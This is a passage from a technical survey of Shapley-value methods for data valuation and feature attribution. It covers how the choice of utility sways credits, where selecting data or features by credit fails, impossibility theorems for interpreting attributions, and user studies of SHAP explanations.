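Leave-one-out is robust to how an analyst writes down the utility, but that alone is not enough reason to adopt it. It gives identical examples zero value. It is also very sensitive to chance in training, and its rankings were close to random in Wang and Jia's repeated training runs. However, it needs only one model per example plus the full model, so an honest analyst can repeat the calculation many times.

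### Fixing, testing or agreeing on the utility

A valuator can guard against suspicion by publishing the learning algorithm, the score, the test data and the treatment of small coalitions before calculating any credits. This prevents them from choosing a utility after seeing who gains. They can still try out utilities on similar data first, and publishing doesn't give an honest valuator a reason to prefer one utility to another. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) calls for more openness about how people value data. Diehl and Wilson think openness may not be enough while the choice of utility remains unrestricted.

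Another reply is to report how much the credits depend on the choice of performance score. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, compared rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on F1 for eight data sets. They used a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On the credit data set, the correlation was 0.87 for the Banzhaf value but −0.47 for the Shapley value, which means that examples the Shapley value ranked high under one score tended to rank low under the other. The correlation was usually higher for the Banzhaf value, though on one data set it was 0.40, against 0.67 for the Shapley value.

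The way the two scores treat false positives may explain the negative correlation. Accuracy rises with each true positive and falls by the same amount with each false positive. In the simplified form that Tamine and colleagues use to compare scores, F1 depends only on the true positives. A training example that makes the model predict the positive class more often can therefore raise F1 and lower accuracy.

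Tamine and colleagues use linearity to show where a ranking would change. Suppose a company trains a language model to be both helpful and harmless. One training example has credits of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another has 1 and 2. The first example ranks higher whenever helpfulness has more than a third of the total weight. If the company is sure that it will always give helpfulness at least half, the order of these two examples will not change. The method treats each example's pair of credits as a point on a plane and measures how far one can change the weights before the ranking of the whole data set shifts. A low score indicates that the ranking mostly reflects the choice of utility. Diehl and Wilson wrote their search algorithms for a biased valuator, but an honest one can also use them to check how much a ranking depends on that choice.

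A range is useful to someone looking for mislabelled data, who can ignore the examples whose rank is uncertain. It is less useful for paying contributors, because each payment has to be a single amount.

Diehl and Wilson put more weight on agreement, arguing that the axioms carry practical authority only if the people affected accept how the valuation defines and scores its hypothetical models. They suggest pipelines that record where each choice came from, utilities that the parties settle together, and standards for particular industries. They also see promise in utilities that estimate the money a model would earn, which is closer to what a coalition's worth means in game theory. The efficiency axiom would then have a purpose again, because there would be a real sum to divide. Agreement will be hard to reach once contributors can calculate which utility favours them, because any change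 that raises one share of a fixed total lowers another. The parties would do better to settle the utility before anyone has seen the credits.

### Large groups of data owners

In their 2026 analysis, which gave the example of retailers pooling their records, Tamine and colleagues show how one owner's Shapley value changes as the number of owners grows. This bears on whether the treatment of small coalitions matters less as more people contribute. They keep that owner's data fixed and add other owners drawn at random from the same population, assuming that a coalition's worth depends smoothly on the mix of its pooled data.

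Suppose the owner has $n_i$ examples and the others have $\bar n$ each on average. If she joins $k$ others, her data make up roughly $n_i/(k\bar n)$ of the pool and shift its mix by about that fraction. Let $c_i$ be the rate at which the worth changes as the mix moves from the population average towards her data. Her marginal contribution is then about $c_i n_i/(k\bar n)$. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same weight, so with $I$ owners it is approximately

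$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\right).$$

The sum in brackets grows like $\log I$, so the credit shrinks like $(\log I)/I$. The approximation error shrinks like $1/I$, so the relative error shrinks only like $1/\log I$. Halving the relative error therefore requires squaring the number of owners.

With 1,000 owners, the sum is about 7.5, and coalitions of fewer than 100 others still supply about 69% of it. Most of the credit therefore comes from the smallest tenth of coalition sizes, where the analyst had the most freedom to choose in Diehl and Wilson's tests.

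Because $c_i$ in the formula compares an owner's data with the population average, the terms $n_i c_i$ cancel out across the population, and the approximate credits add up to about zero however good the pooled model is. The total that efficiency requires comes from the small remainder that the formula omits. In a large group, the Shapley value therefore mostly measures how far an owner's data shift the mix in a useful or harmful direction, and an owner with typical data gets little credit. This is consistent with the negative credit for Nottingham, whose patients differed from the rest.

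Estimates have to be more precise as the group grows, because even a tiny error may be larger than an owner's credit. Tamine and colleagues guarantee a small relative error when the number of sampled orders is large compared with $I^2/(\log I)^2$, which is about 21,000 for 1,000 owners. In simulations with up to 3,500 owners, the estimates improved faster than this guarantee suggests, because the guarantee allows for more variation than occurred.

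The simulations used an artificial utility that met the assumptions exactly, with no model to train. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover many utilities that come from complex training. Its most restrictive assumption is that worth depends on the mix of the data and not on the amount. Under this assumption, no coalition's worth would change if every owner supplied each record twice, or supplied ten times as much new data in the same proportions, although most models would improve with the new data.

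## Selecting features or data by their credited value

A company that can't afford to train on all its data, or to collect every feature for every applicant, has to decide what to keep. A common procedure is to compute each player's Shapley value and keep the $k$ players with the highest values. Fryer and colleagues found several papers that recommend or use this procedure for selecting features, and they worry that people rely too heavily on the axioms as a guarantee that it works. The axioms concern how to divide the worth of all the players together, but selection requires knowing which smaller group would do best on its own.

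### When the top two are the wrong pair

Fryer and colleagues show the difference with a three-player game. Player 1 knows a secret that is worth 0 to her alone but lets any coalition of her and at least one other player achieve the maximum of 10. Players 2 and 3 are worth 7 each alone and 7 together.

Player 1 adds nothing if she arrives first and 3 otherwise, so her Shapley value is 2. Players 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so they split the remaining 8 equally and get 4 each. Selecting the two players with the highest values therefore keeps players 2 and 3, who are worth 7 together, although either of them with player 1 would be worth 10.

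Symmetry makes this hard to fix by changing the weights. The best order in which to add the players is 2, 1, 3, which gives values of 7, 10 and 10. But a measure that satisfies symmetry gives players 2 and 3 equal credit, so unless all three tie, player 1 comes either before both or after both. For example, ranking the players by their leave-one-out values of 3, 0 and 0 selects a best pair, but it would also select player 1 rather than player 2 if only one player could stay.

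Efficiency causes trouble when extra players lower the worth. Suppose we subtract 1 from the worth of each set in this game for every player in it, so that the best pair is worth 8 and the full set 7. The Shapley values fall to 1, 3 and 3, which add up to the worth of the full set. A rule that keeps every player with positive credit would keep all three, even though the best pair is worth more. Statisticians often compare models with scores that penalize each extra feature in this way, such as the Akaike information criterion.

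Even without such costs, players can receive credit for what they add to coalitions that nobody would choose. Fryer and colleagues simulated a version of the taxi game in which the outcome is roughly the largest of three features, which average 5, 10 and 20. The feature averaging 20 predicted the outcome as well alone as all three did together, but the other two received 40% of the credit.

### Simulations with redundant features

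Symmetry also gives two strongly correlated features nearly equal credit, although a good selection might need only one of them. Fryer and colleagues tested how much redundancy matters, starting with an example by Ma and Tourani. In it, the outcome is the sum of three independent features, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, plus noise. A fourth feature, $Z$, is the same sum plus separate noise of the same size. Once the first three features are known, $Z$ adds no information about the outcome.

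If a coalition's worth is the share of the outcome's variance that its features explain, $Z$ gets a Shapley value of 0.26 and the others get 0.16 each. The three features with the highest values are $Z$ and two of the $X$ features, and together they explain 62.5% of the variance. The three $X$ features together explain 75%.

Ranking is itself part of the problem. $Z$ alone explains 56% of the variance, compared with 25% for each $X$, so it is the best choice when keeping only one feature, but it isn't in the best set of three. No single ranking can therefore select the best set at both sizes, whichever axioms it satisfies.

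Feature selection also depends on the choice of game. Fryer and colleagues fitted an ensemble of decision trees to a million simulated cases and compared two popular measures. One averages the absolute SHAP values over the data, and the other, SAGE, divides the reduction in the model's prediction error among the features. In another simulation, a feature with four values affected the outcome only through two binary features.

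| Simulation | Feature or features | Average absolute SHAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sum | $Z$ (redundant) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Noisy sum | Each $X$ | 1.1 | 4 |
| Two binary causes | Four-valued feature (redundant) | 1.43 | 0.0003 |
| Two binary causes | The binary features | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.080 and 0.079 |

SHAP ranked the redundant feature first both times, and SAGE ranked it last. But both methods failed in a simulation modelled on the game with the secret. The first feature belonged to both of the best pairs, yet SAGE and SHAP each gave it the lowest value. Its SAGE value was 4.6, against 5.8 and 5.9 for the others.

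Fryer and colleagues built these cases to expose problems, so we can't use them to estimate how often selection fails on real data. In the simulation based on the secret, they tried 6,561 combinations of two settings, and the problem appeared only in narrow bands. But the examples are enough to establish their conclusion that the axioms provide no general guarantee for selection.

### Discarding features with no credit

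Removing only the features whose average absolute SHAP value is close to zero is more cautious but can also fail. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct models in which a feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero for every real input but still affects the output.

In a small example of this, features $x$ and $y$ take the values −1, 0 and 1, but the data contain only the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common. The model outputs $-x$ for these inputs and $3x$ for inputs where neither feature is zero, which never occur in the data.

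In the marginal game for the input (1, 0), knowing only $x$ is worth 1, because the output is −1 when $y$ is zero and 3 when it isn't, and each happens half the time. Knowing nothing or only $y$ is worth 0, and knowing both is worth −1. Feature $x$ therefore adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its credit is zero. All the credit goes to $y$, which has no effect on the output for any real input. Someone who selected features by these credits would discard $x$, the only feature the model needs.

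Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled data include inputs such as (1, 1), where $x$ gets a credit of 2, so its average credit is no longer zero. They prove that a feature has zero credit on every input that shuffling can produce exactly when the model ignores it on all of those inputs, and that a small average credit guarantees a small effect. A version of this guarantee holds for KernelSHAP's output, even if that output estimates the true Shapley values poorly.

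This makes discarding safe, but it can keep features that the model doesn't need. In the example, $y$ also gets credit on the shuffled data, though the model could do without it on every real input. The result also doesn't help someone who must choose among several features that the model does use.

### Different best subsets with the same values

The evidence on selecting training data by Shapley value is mixed. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) reports that an approximation of Data Shapley for language models selects data better than methods based on leave-one-out. Other studies found Data Shapley no better than choosing at random. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out to explain the inconsistency in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

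They prove a limit on how well any decision rule that uses only the Shapley values can judge which of two training sets gives the better model. The rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first set is at least as good, plus its worst-case chance of being right when the second set is better, is at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The result holds for any two different training sets, provided that neither is empty or contains all the data.

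The reason is that the values discard most of the information in the game. A utility for $n$ examples has $2^n-1$ free numbers, one for each non-empty coalition, and the Shapley value reduces these to $n$. With twenty examples, it reduces 1,048,575 numbers to 20. The reduction is linear, so there are $2^n-1-n$ independent ways to change the utility without changing any credit.

We can change the worth of some coalitions without changing any example's Shapley value by choosing a group of two or more examples and adding 1 to the worth of every coalition that contains exactly one of them. In any order, the contribution of the first group member added rises by 1, the contribution of the second falls by 1, and all other contributions stay the same. Each member is as likely to be first as second, so no example's average contribution changes. Adding a large enough multiple of such a change can reverse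 which of two training sets has the higher worth.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which three clients could supply data and the test set is drawn equally from three sources. In one case, each client has data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both have data from the same two sources, and client 3 has data from the third. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Clients chosen | Separate sources | Overlapping sources |
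|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both columns. With separate sources, all pairs are equally good. With overlapping sources, a buyer who can afford only two clients must include client 3, but the Shapley values don't show this. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, extend the example to a family of games in which all three values are zero and the worths of the three pairs can be any numbers.

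Changing the weights doesn't help, since Wang and colleagues prove the same result for the Banzhaf and leave-one-out values. But the theorem covers every possible utility, and its proof uses arbitrarily large changes in worth, whereas accuracy stays between 0 and 1. The theorem also assumes that selection uses only the final values, but anyone who estimated them by retraining has already scored thousands of subsets and could use those scores directly.

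### Utilities for which ranking works

Selection by Shapley value does work when one example is better than another whatever else is in the training set. Wang and colleagues prove this for utilities of the form

$$v(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr),$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. The best $k$ examples are then those with the largest weights. An example with a larger weight adds at least as much to every coalition as one with a smaller weight, so its Shapley value is at least as high. The game with the secret doesn't have this form, because player 1 is worth less than player 3 alone but more than player 3 in the company of player 2.

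This success depends little on the axioms that single out the Shapley value. The proof requires only that the weights on the marginal contributions be positive, so the Banzhaf value would work just as well. If $f$ is strictly increasing, even ranking the examples by what each achieves alone gives the right order.

A related result covers data sets that mix clean and bad examples. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, the clean examples have the highest Shapley values and together form the best set of their size. This helps explain why Data Shapley is good at finding wrong labels.

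Wang and colleagues' experiments fit this account. They selected from sets of 200 training examples and compared the results with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, Data Shapley's selections were slightly better or worse than the average random subset, and much worse than the best one. When they flipped many of the labels, its selections came close to or beat the best random subset. They also suggest checking, before using the method, how well a utility of the form above fits the subset scores already collected. Data Shapley selected well when the fit was good, but its results varied widely when the fit was poor.

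Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential-Decision-Making*. They show that selecting the examples with the highest Shapley or Banzhaf values amounts to approximating the utility as a sum of fixed amounts, one per example, and taking the examples with the largest amounts. This is optimal if the examples contribute independently, and becomes less reliable the more an example's contribution depends on which others are present. Tian and colleagues summarize the guarantee for utilities with diminishing returns. If every example adds at least a fraction $r$ of its solo gain when it joins all the others, the top $k$ examples achieve at least $r^2$ of the best possible worth, or a quarter when $r$ is one half.

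### Duplicates

Exact duplicates bring $r$ down to zero, since a second copy adds nothing once the first is there. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the ranking can then fail. Suppose a spam filter's training data cover eleven topics, with ten identical e-mails on each. Covering the first topic adds 4.1 points of accuracy, and covering any other adds 4. The ten copies share their topic's credit equally, so each e-mail gets 0.41 if it is on the first topic and 0.40 if it is on another. Keeping only the ten e-mails with the highest Shapley values therefore means keeping ten copies of the same one, which gains 4.1 points, whereas keeping one e-mail on each of ten topics, including the first, would gain 40.1.

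When credit is used for selection, sharing it among copies hides that the first copy is valuable and the others are worthless. Sharing would be reasonable if different people had each supplied a copy. Patel and colleagues advise removing duplicates and making sure that the data cover all the important cases before ranking. The ranking in this example works if there is one e-mail per topic. Xiao and colleagues first divide credit among clusters of similar examples, and report accuracy gains of up to 5 percentage points.

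Greedy selection also avoids the problem. It builds the set one example at a time, adding whichever improves the current set most, so it skips the remaining copies once it has one. But it does poorly if the filter needs several e-mails on a topic before it learns anything, because the first e-mail then brings no improvement. Patel and colleagues prove that if the number required is hidden and differs between topics, no selection method can guarantee a fixed share of the best result.

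### Scoring each test case separately

Tian and colleagues' method, NASH, keeps the Shapley value but stops adding up the credits across test cases. A training example gets a separate Shapley value $\phi_i(v_t)$ for each test case $t$, where $v_t(S)$ is 1 if the model trained on $S$ gets that case right and 0 if it doesn't. The method then looks for the set $M$ of $k$ examples that maximizes

$$\sum_t F\Bigl(\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(v_t)\Bigr),$$

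where $F$ is a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly. Further credit on a test case that the chosen examples already handle well therefore counts for less than credit on a neglected one. If $F$ were a straight line, linearity would turn the sum back into ordinary Data Shapley.

In the example with overlapping sources, clients 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for each of the first two sources, and client 3 has zero. For the last source, client 3 has a value of 1 and the others have zero. If $F$ is the square root, clients 1 and 2 together score $1+1+0=2$, while clients 1 and 3 score $\sqrt{1/2}+\sqrt{1/2}+1\approx2.41$, so the method ranks the better pair higher. With separate sources, every pair correctly scores 2.

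Tian and colleagues use $F(x)=-e^{-\lambda x}$ and choose the examples greedily. If no value is negative, this achieves at least 63% of the highest possible score, with the empty set scored as zero. Real data include harmful examples, so this condition fails. In one data set, however, the objective nearly satisfied the property that the guarantee relies on after they removed the 20% of examples with the lowest values. The method needs no extra training because the models that give the overall accuracy also give the result for each test case. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples, with 5,000 test cases, took about 53 seconds once the values were known.

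Tian and colleagues tested NASH with logistic regression on small data sets, typically with 200 training examples and 2,000 test cases, and with two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B. The language tasks were classifying film reviews, recognizing paraphrases and judging whether one sentence implies another, and the methods selected from between 2,490 and 8,530 examples. In the six main comparisons, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. On the language tasks, it also beat three methods that estimate each example's influence from a trained model. NASH still beat Data Shapley when Tian and colleagues added wrong labels, and it also improved selection by Banzhaf and Beta Shapley values. Every concave function they tried did better than a linear one.

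These results are encouraging, but Tian and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, measured accuracy on the same cases they had used to compute the values. NASH uses a separate score for each of those cases, so it can overfit to them more easily than Data Shapley can, and some of its lead might disappear on new data.

The theory behind the method assumes that, for a given test case, each training example either never hurts the model's prediction or never helps it. In a check on one data set, no training example violated this in more than 0.16% of trials. Those trials include the ones in which adding the example changed nothing, so the figure doesn't show how often an example that changed a prediction had an effect opposite to its usual one. Under this assumption, the sum of a subset's values usually indicates whether the model will get the test case right. But Tian and colleagues prove this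 for subsets drawn at random, and a selection method is designed to find unusual ones.

NASH shows that Shapley values can be useful for selecting from clean data, but the counting argument still applies. With 200 examples and 2,000 test cases, it uses 400,000 numbers instead of 200, still a tiny fraction of $2^{200}-1$. With only one test case, NASH would choose the same examples as an ordinary ranking. It does better because accuracy is an average over many test cases that need different training data, and keeping separate values for each case preserves some of those differences.

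Tian and colleagues also accept that equitable credits needn't be good for selection, that giving up the efficiency axiom can improve a ranking, and that ranking under the symmetry axiom selects identical examples together. Symmetry doesn't cause this problem in their own method, because two copies have the same value on every test case and choosing one makes the other less useful. They recommend the original Shapley values for rewarding data owners, and change only how a selector uses them.

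## Testing whether attributions tell users what a model will do

People often take a positive feature attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the model's output. None of the axioms requires this, and Kumar and colleagues show with a single feature that this interpretation can be badly wrong.

Their model is $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution. Both $x$ and the output average 0. A person at $x=1$ gets an output of 2, and because $x$ is the only feature, efficiency assigns it the whole +2 difference from the average output. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's output, because 2 is the model's maximum. Yet they may expect a higher $x$ to raise it, since their $x$ is above average and its credit is positive.

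The same model treats other people like this:

| $x$ | Output | Credit to $x$ | Output if $x$ rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |

The people at 0 and 2 get the same credit, but raising $x$ helps one and hurts the other. Switching to the Banzhaf or leave-one-out value wouldn't change this, because all semivalues agree when there is only one player.

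The sign of a credit can mislead users even in a linear model. If a lender's score rises steadily with income, an applicant who earns less than average gets a negative credit for income, although earning more would raise her score. But a reader who knows the average income can infer from the negative credit for a below-average value that the score rises with income. So users might predict the effect of a change correctly if they compare each value with its average instead of relying on the sign alone, at least for simple models.

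### Two claims about one model

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that no way of interpreting attributions is reliable for every model in a moderately rich class. They treat interpretation as a hypothesis test. Suppose a reader wants to decide whether raising one applicant's income by 10,000 raises or lowers the model's score. She sees the credits of all the features and may use any decision rule, including a randomized one.

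A rule's grade is its lowest probability of answering correctly on any model for which the score rises, plus its lowest probability on any model for which the score falls. A perfect rule gets 2. A coin toss gets 1, and so does always answering "rises", which is right whenever the score rises and wrong whenever it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the credits can get more than 1. The limit that Wang, Yang and colleagues proved for choosing between training sets by Shapley value has the same form.

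The theorem covers measures that satisfy efficiency and a linearity condition, among them SHAP and integrated gradients. The linearity condition concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, and requires each feature's credit to depend only on its own function. Together with efficiency, this fixes the credits in such a model. If $g_j$ is the function for feature $j$, its credit is

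$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)],$$

where the average is over the baseline distribution. In the marginal and baseline games, the four classical axioms lead to the same formula.

Two other assumptions are that the class of models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the applicant doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the reader is asking about. Neural networks easily satisfy the first.

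### Same credits, opposite behaviour

The proof starts with a model that behaves one way near the applicant and builds a second model that behaves the opposite way there. It then changes the second model far from the applicant until the two models' credits match. Suppose the applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline consists of three equally common incomes. The table shows what income adds to the score in three models.

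| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 50,000 (the applicant) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60,000 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit to income | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the applicant's income rises to 60,000, her score goes up by 2 in model A, goes down by 2 in model B and stays the same in model C. Income's credit is 2 in all three models, because their different outputs for people earning 20,000 offset the differences at 60,000. If the models treat every other feature alike, all the other credits match too.

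Because A and B have identical credits, a decision rule based on the credits must give each answer with the same probability for both. If it answers "rises" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for A and $1-p$ for B. These add up to 1, so the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right in the two cases can't add up to more than 1. Comparing A with C gives the same limit for testing whether the model responds to a feature at all in this range, for example when looking for a spurious feature.

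Efficiency plays a smaller part in this failure than the theorem's wording suggests. In a model that adds up separate functions, income makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition in the marginal game, so every weighted average of those contributions is the same. The Banzhaf, leave-one-out and asymmetric Shapley values therefore also give income a credit of 2. The failure comes from the game, which compares the applicant with people who may be nothing like her. Choosing different axioms for dividing up the difference between them won't show what small changes to her income would do.

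Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe their theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* as complementary to this one. Their theorem concerns rankings of features that carry nearly the same information, but neither the three-model example above nor the one-feature example needs correlated features.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem doesn't apply to every question, because users can answer some of them from the credits. In the marginal and baseline games, a nonzero credit proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, since the null-player axiom would otherwise make the credit zero. But the user can't tell from it whether the model uses the feature near her own input. A zero credit doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues show with models they built.

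Simple models avoid it too. In a linear model, the slope near the applicant is the same as the slope everywhere else, so changing one changes the other. Knowing that a lender never lets the score fall as income rises helps in a similar way. It rules out model B but not model C, so the reader would know that more income can't lower the score, but not whether it would raise it.

For very small changes, the gradient at the input predicts how the output will change. In the one-feature example, the gradient is 2 at $x=0$ and −2 at $x=2$, so it distinguishes the two people whose credits were equal. The gradient doesn't satisfy efficiency, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Integrated gradients do satisfy efficiency, but they lose this local information by averaging the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. The plain gradient is unreliable for larger changes. At $x=0$ it is positive,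 yet raising $x$ by 3 lowers the output from 1 to −2.

When features are correlated, the conditional game gives a feature credit for what it reveals about the others. This violates the linearity condition, so the proof doesn't cover the conditional game. The one-feature example still applies to it, because the conditional and marginal games are identical when there is only one feature.

A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns the worst case. A bank might never train a model like Model B, which gives its best score to people earning 50,000 and a lower one to people earning 60,000. If very few people in the baseline earned 20,000, the models would also have to score those few people very differently for the averages to match. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limit by showing that, under one way of drawing models at random, the sign of the credit is wrong on average at least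 a quarter of the time. That error rate is high for a bank telling people how to improve their applications, but the sign could still be right more often than a coin toss.

### Experiments and direct querying

Evidence about ordinary models has to come from experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions of neural networks on eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used them for practical tasks such as finding a change that would improve the output and detecting features that the model doesn't respond to. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than random guessing. These results suggest that the theorem matters for ordinary models too, though eight data sets can't show how often attributions fail in general.

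They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether an extra 10,000 of income would raise an applicant's score, the bank can enter the higher income and run the model again. This single evaluation distinguishes models A, B and C.

The bank needs more evaluations to answer broader questions, such as how often the score rises when several features change by random amounts within some range. It can draw such changes at random and count how often the score rises. Estimating the share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 evaluations, regardless of the number of features. In their own example, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 are needed. That is far more than integrated gradients usually needs, though not unusual for baseline Shapley on images.

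Querying the model can be seen as computing an attribution with a well-chosen baseline. If the baseline is the same applicant with 10,000 more income, the efficiency axiom requires the credit to income to equal the current score minus the score at the higher income. The theorem's assumption about the baseline excludes this case because the baseline lies within the range the reader asked about.

It also shares two of the marginal game's problems: the changed form may describe someone who couldn't exist, and the applicant can't learn from the result what would happen if she found a better job. The bank also has to run the queries for her, since she has no access to the model.

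Querying the model has the advantage that the answer needn't be one number per feature. Suppose a model outputs $x^2$ and people can change $x$ by at most 1. Someone at −2 gains only by lowering $x$, while someone at 2 gains only by raising it. A measure whose sign showed the helpful direction would have to be negative at −2 and positive at 2. Somewhere in between, it would either jump or equal zero, and a zero would wrongly suggest to the person there that no change helps. She could instead query the model to see which changes help.

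### The contrastive defence

Defenders can reply that credits were never meant to predict anything. In a 2019 survey of research on how people explain things, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, Miller concludes that explanations answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?" On this view, the credit of +2 at $x=1$ correctly explains why this person scores 2 rather than the average of 0, but it isn't meant to show what would happen at $x=1.5$.

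The defence works well for efficiency, which requires the credits to account for exactly the gap between P and Q. It also makes the theorem less damaging. Models A, B and C all give the applicant a score 2 points above average because of her income, so the three equal credits are correct answers to the contrastive question. Merrick and Taly strengthen the defence by letting the user choose a reference input, so that the credits explain why the model gave this output rather than the output for that input. This avoids comparing the applicant with an average that nobody receives.

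Attributions predict a model's behavior less well when the model has several features. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with both enough income and enough savings, and we compare a refused applicant who has neither with an approved applicant who has both. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the attributions must add up to −1, and the Shapley value gives income and savings −0.5 each.

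The −0.5 for income is the average of two contrasts. If the approved applicant had the refused applicant's income, he would lose his approval, a change of −1. Income would make the same difference for the refused applicant if she had enough savings, but with her actual savings it makes none, so the second contrast is 0.

 The two contrasts are therefore −1 with enough savings and 0 without, and −0.5 describes neither situation.

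This is Kumar and colleagues' main objection to using the credits as advice. Each credit averages many contrasts, and changing one input to the approved applicant's value is only one of them, so users can't read a credit as an action to take, even when the comparison is well chosen. They also doubt that averaging every possible contrast gives a sensible summary, because people explain things by picking out the few contrasts that matter.

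The contrastive reading is the right one for a single credit, and a bank that presents credits this way isn't misleading anyone. But the bank must then drop the predictive reading entirely, including in its advice to applicants it has refused. It can't rely on applicants to distinguish the two readings, since someone who learns that low income lowered her score by 30 points will naturally want to know how a higher income would change it.

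### Early studies of users

The early evidence on whether people do keep them apart is mixed. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) cites a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which such explanations significantly improved people's predictions of a model's output. Of these studies, that experiment comes closest to testing the predictive reading, and its result favours the attributions. The result doesn't conflict with the theorem, which allows credits to be informative about some models.

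Weerts and colleagues instead asked people to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct. In one experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people in US census records really earned more than $50,000. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with only the person's details and the model's confidence, and then with SHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time without the SHAP values and 61% with them. A statistical test indicated that any real difference was smaller than 5 percentage points, so having too few participants doesn't explain the small gain. The SHAP values didn't change how much effort people reported either.

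In another experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about whether Portuguese school pupils would pass mathematics. The SHAP values again made no significant difference to accuracy, but they changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil, 8 of the 27 people who saw SHAP values mentioned the feature "higher education", compared with 1 of the 17 who didn't.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists instead. They planted six problems in the data and gave eleven participants a model to examine. Five participants used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature that people can inspect directly. For one problem, the researchers changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. This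 produced a conspicuous spike in predicted income at 38, but only four of the eleven questioned it. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 data scientists followed. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis represented in a chart explaining one prediction, and more than half didn't understand it at all. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but had no significant effect on how ready for deployment they thought the model was. More experienced participants rated the model as less ready for deployment.

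Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson that found something similar in a company, where managers declared a model useful because the features ranked most important matched their expectations.

### The 2026 audit

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a much more controlled comparison. They work at the University of Porto and at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill in absent features. The versions included:

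- baselines of zero and of the average for each feature
- the marginal game, and a "joint-marginal" version that draws every absent feature separately
- the conditional game
- a counterfactual version, which fills in values that would change the model's prediction
- a "filtered" version, which uses only people whose model outputs fall within a chosen range.

Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed a total of 3,735 cases. The cases came from five data sets covering maternal health, two kinds of credit, income and card fraud. A logistic regression or an ensemble of decision trees made the predictions. Each participant saw cases with different versions of the Shapley value, in random order and without knowing which was which, and some cases with no explanation.

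The screen was otherwise the same every time, showing the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest credits, and automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the baseline. For accuracy and confidence, the baseline is seeing no explanation. For clarity, it is the average across the versions.

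| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

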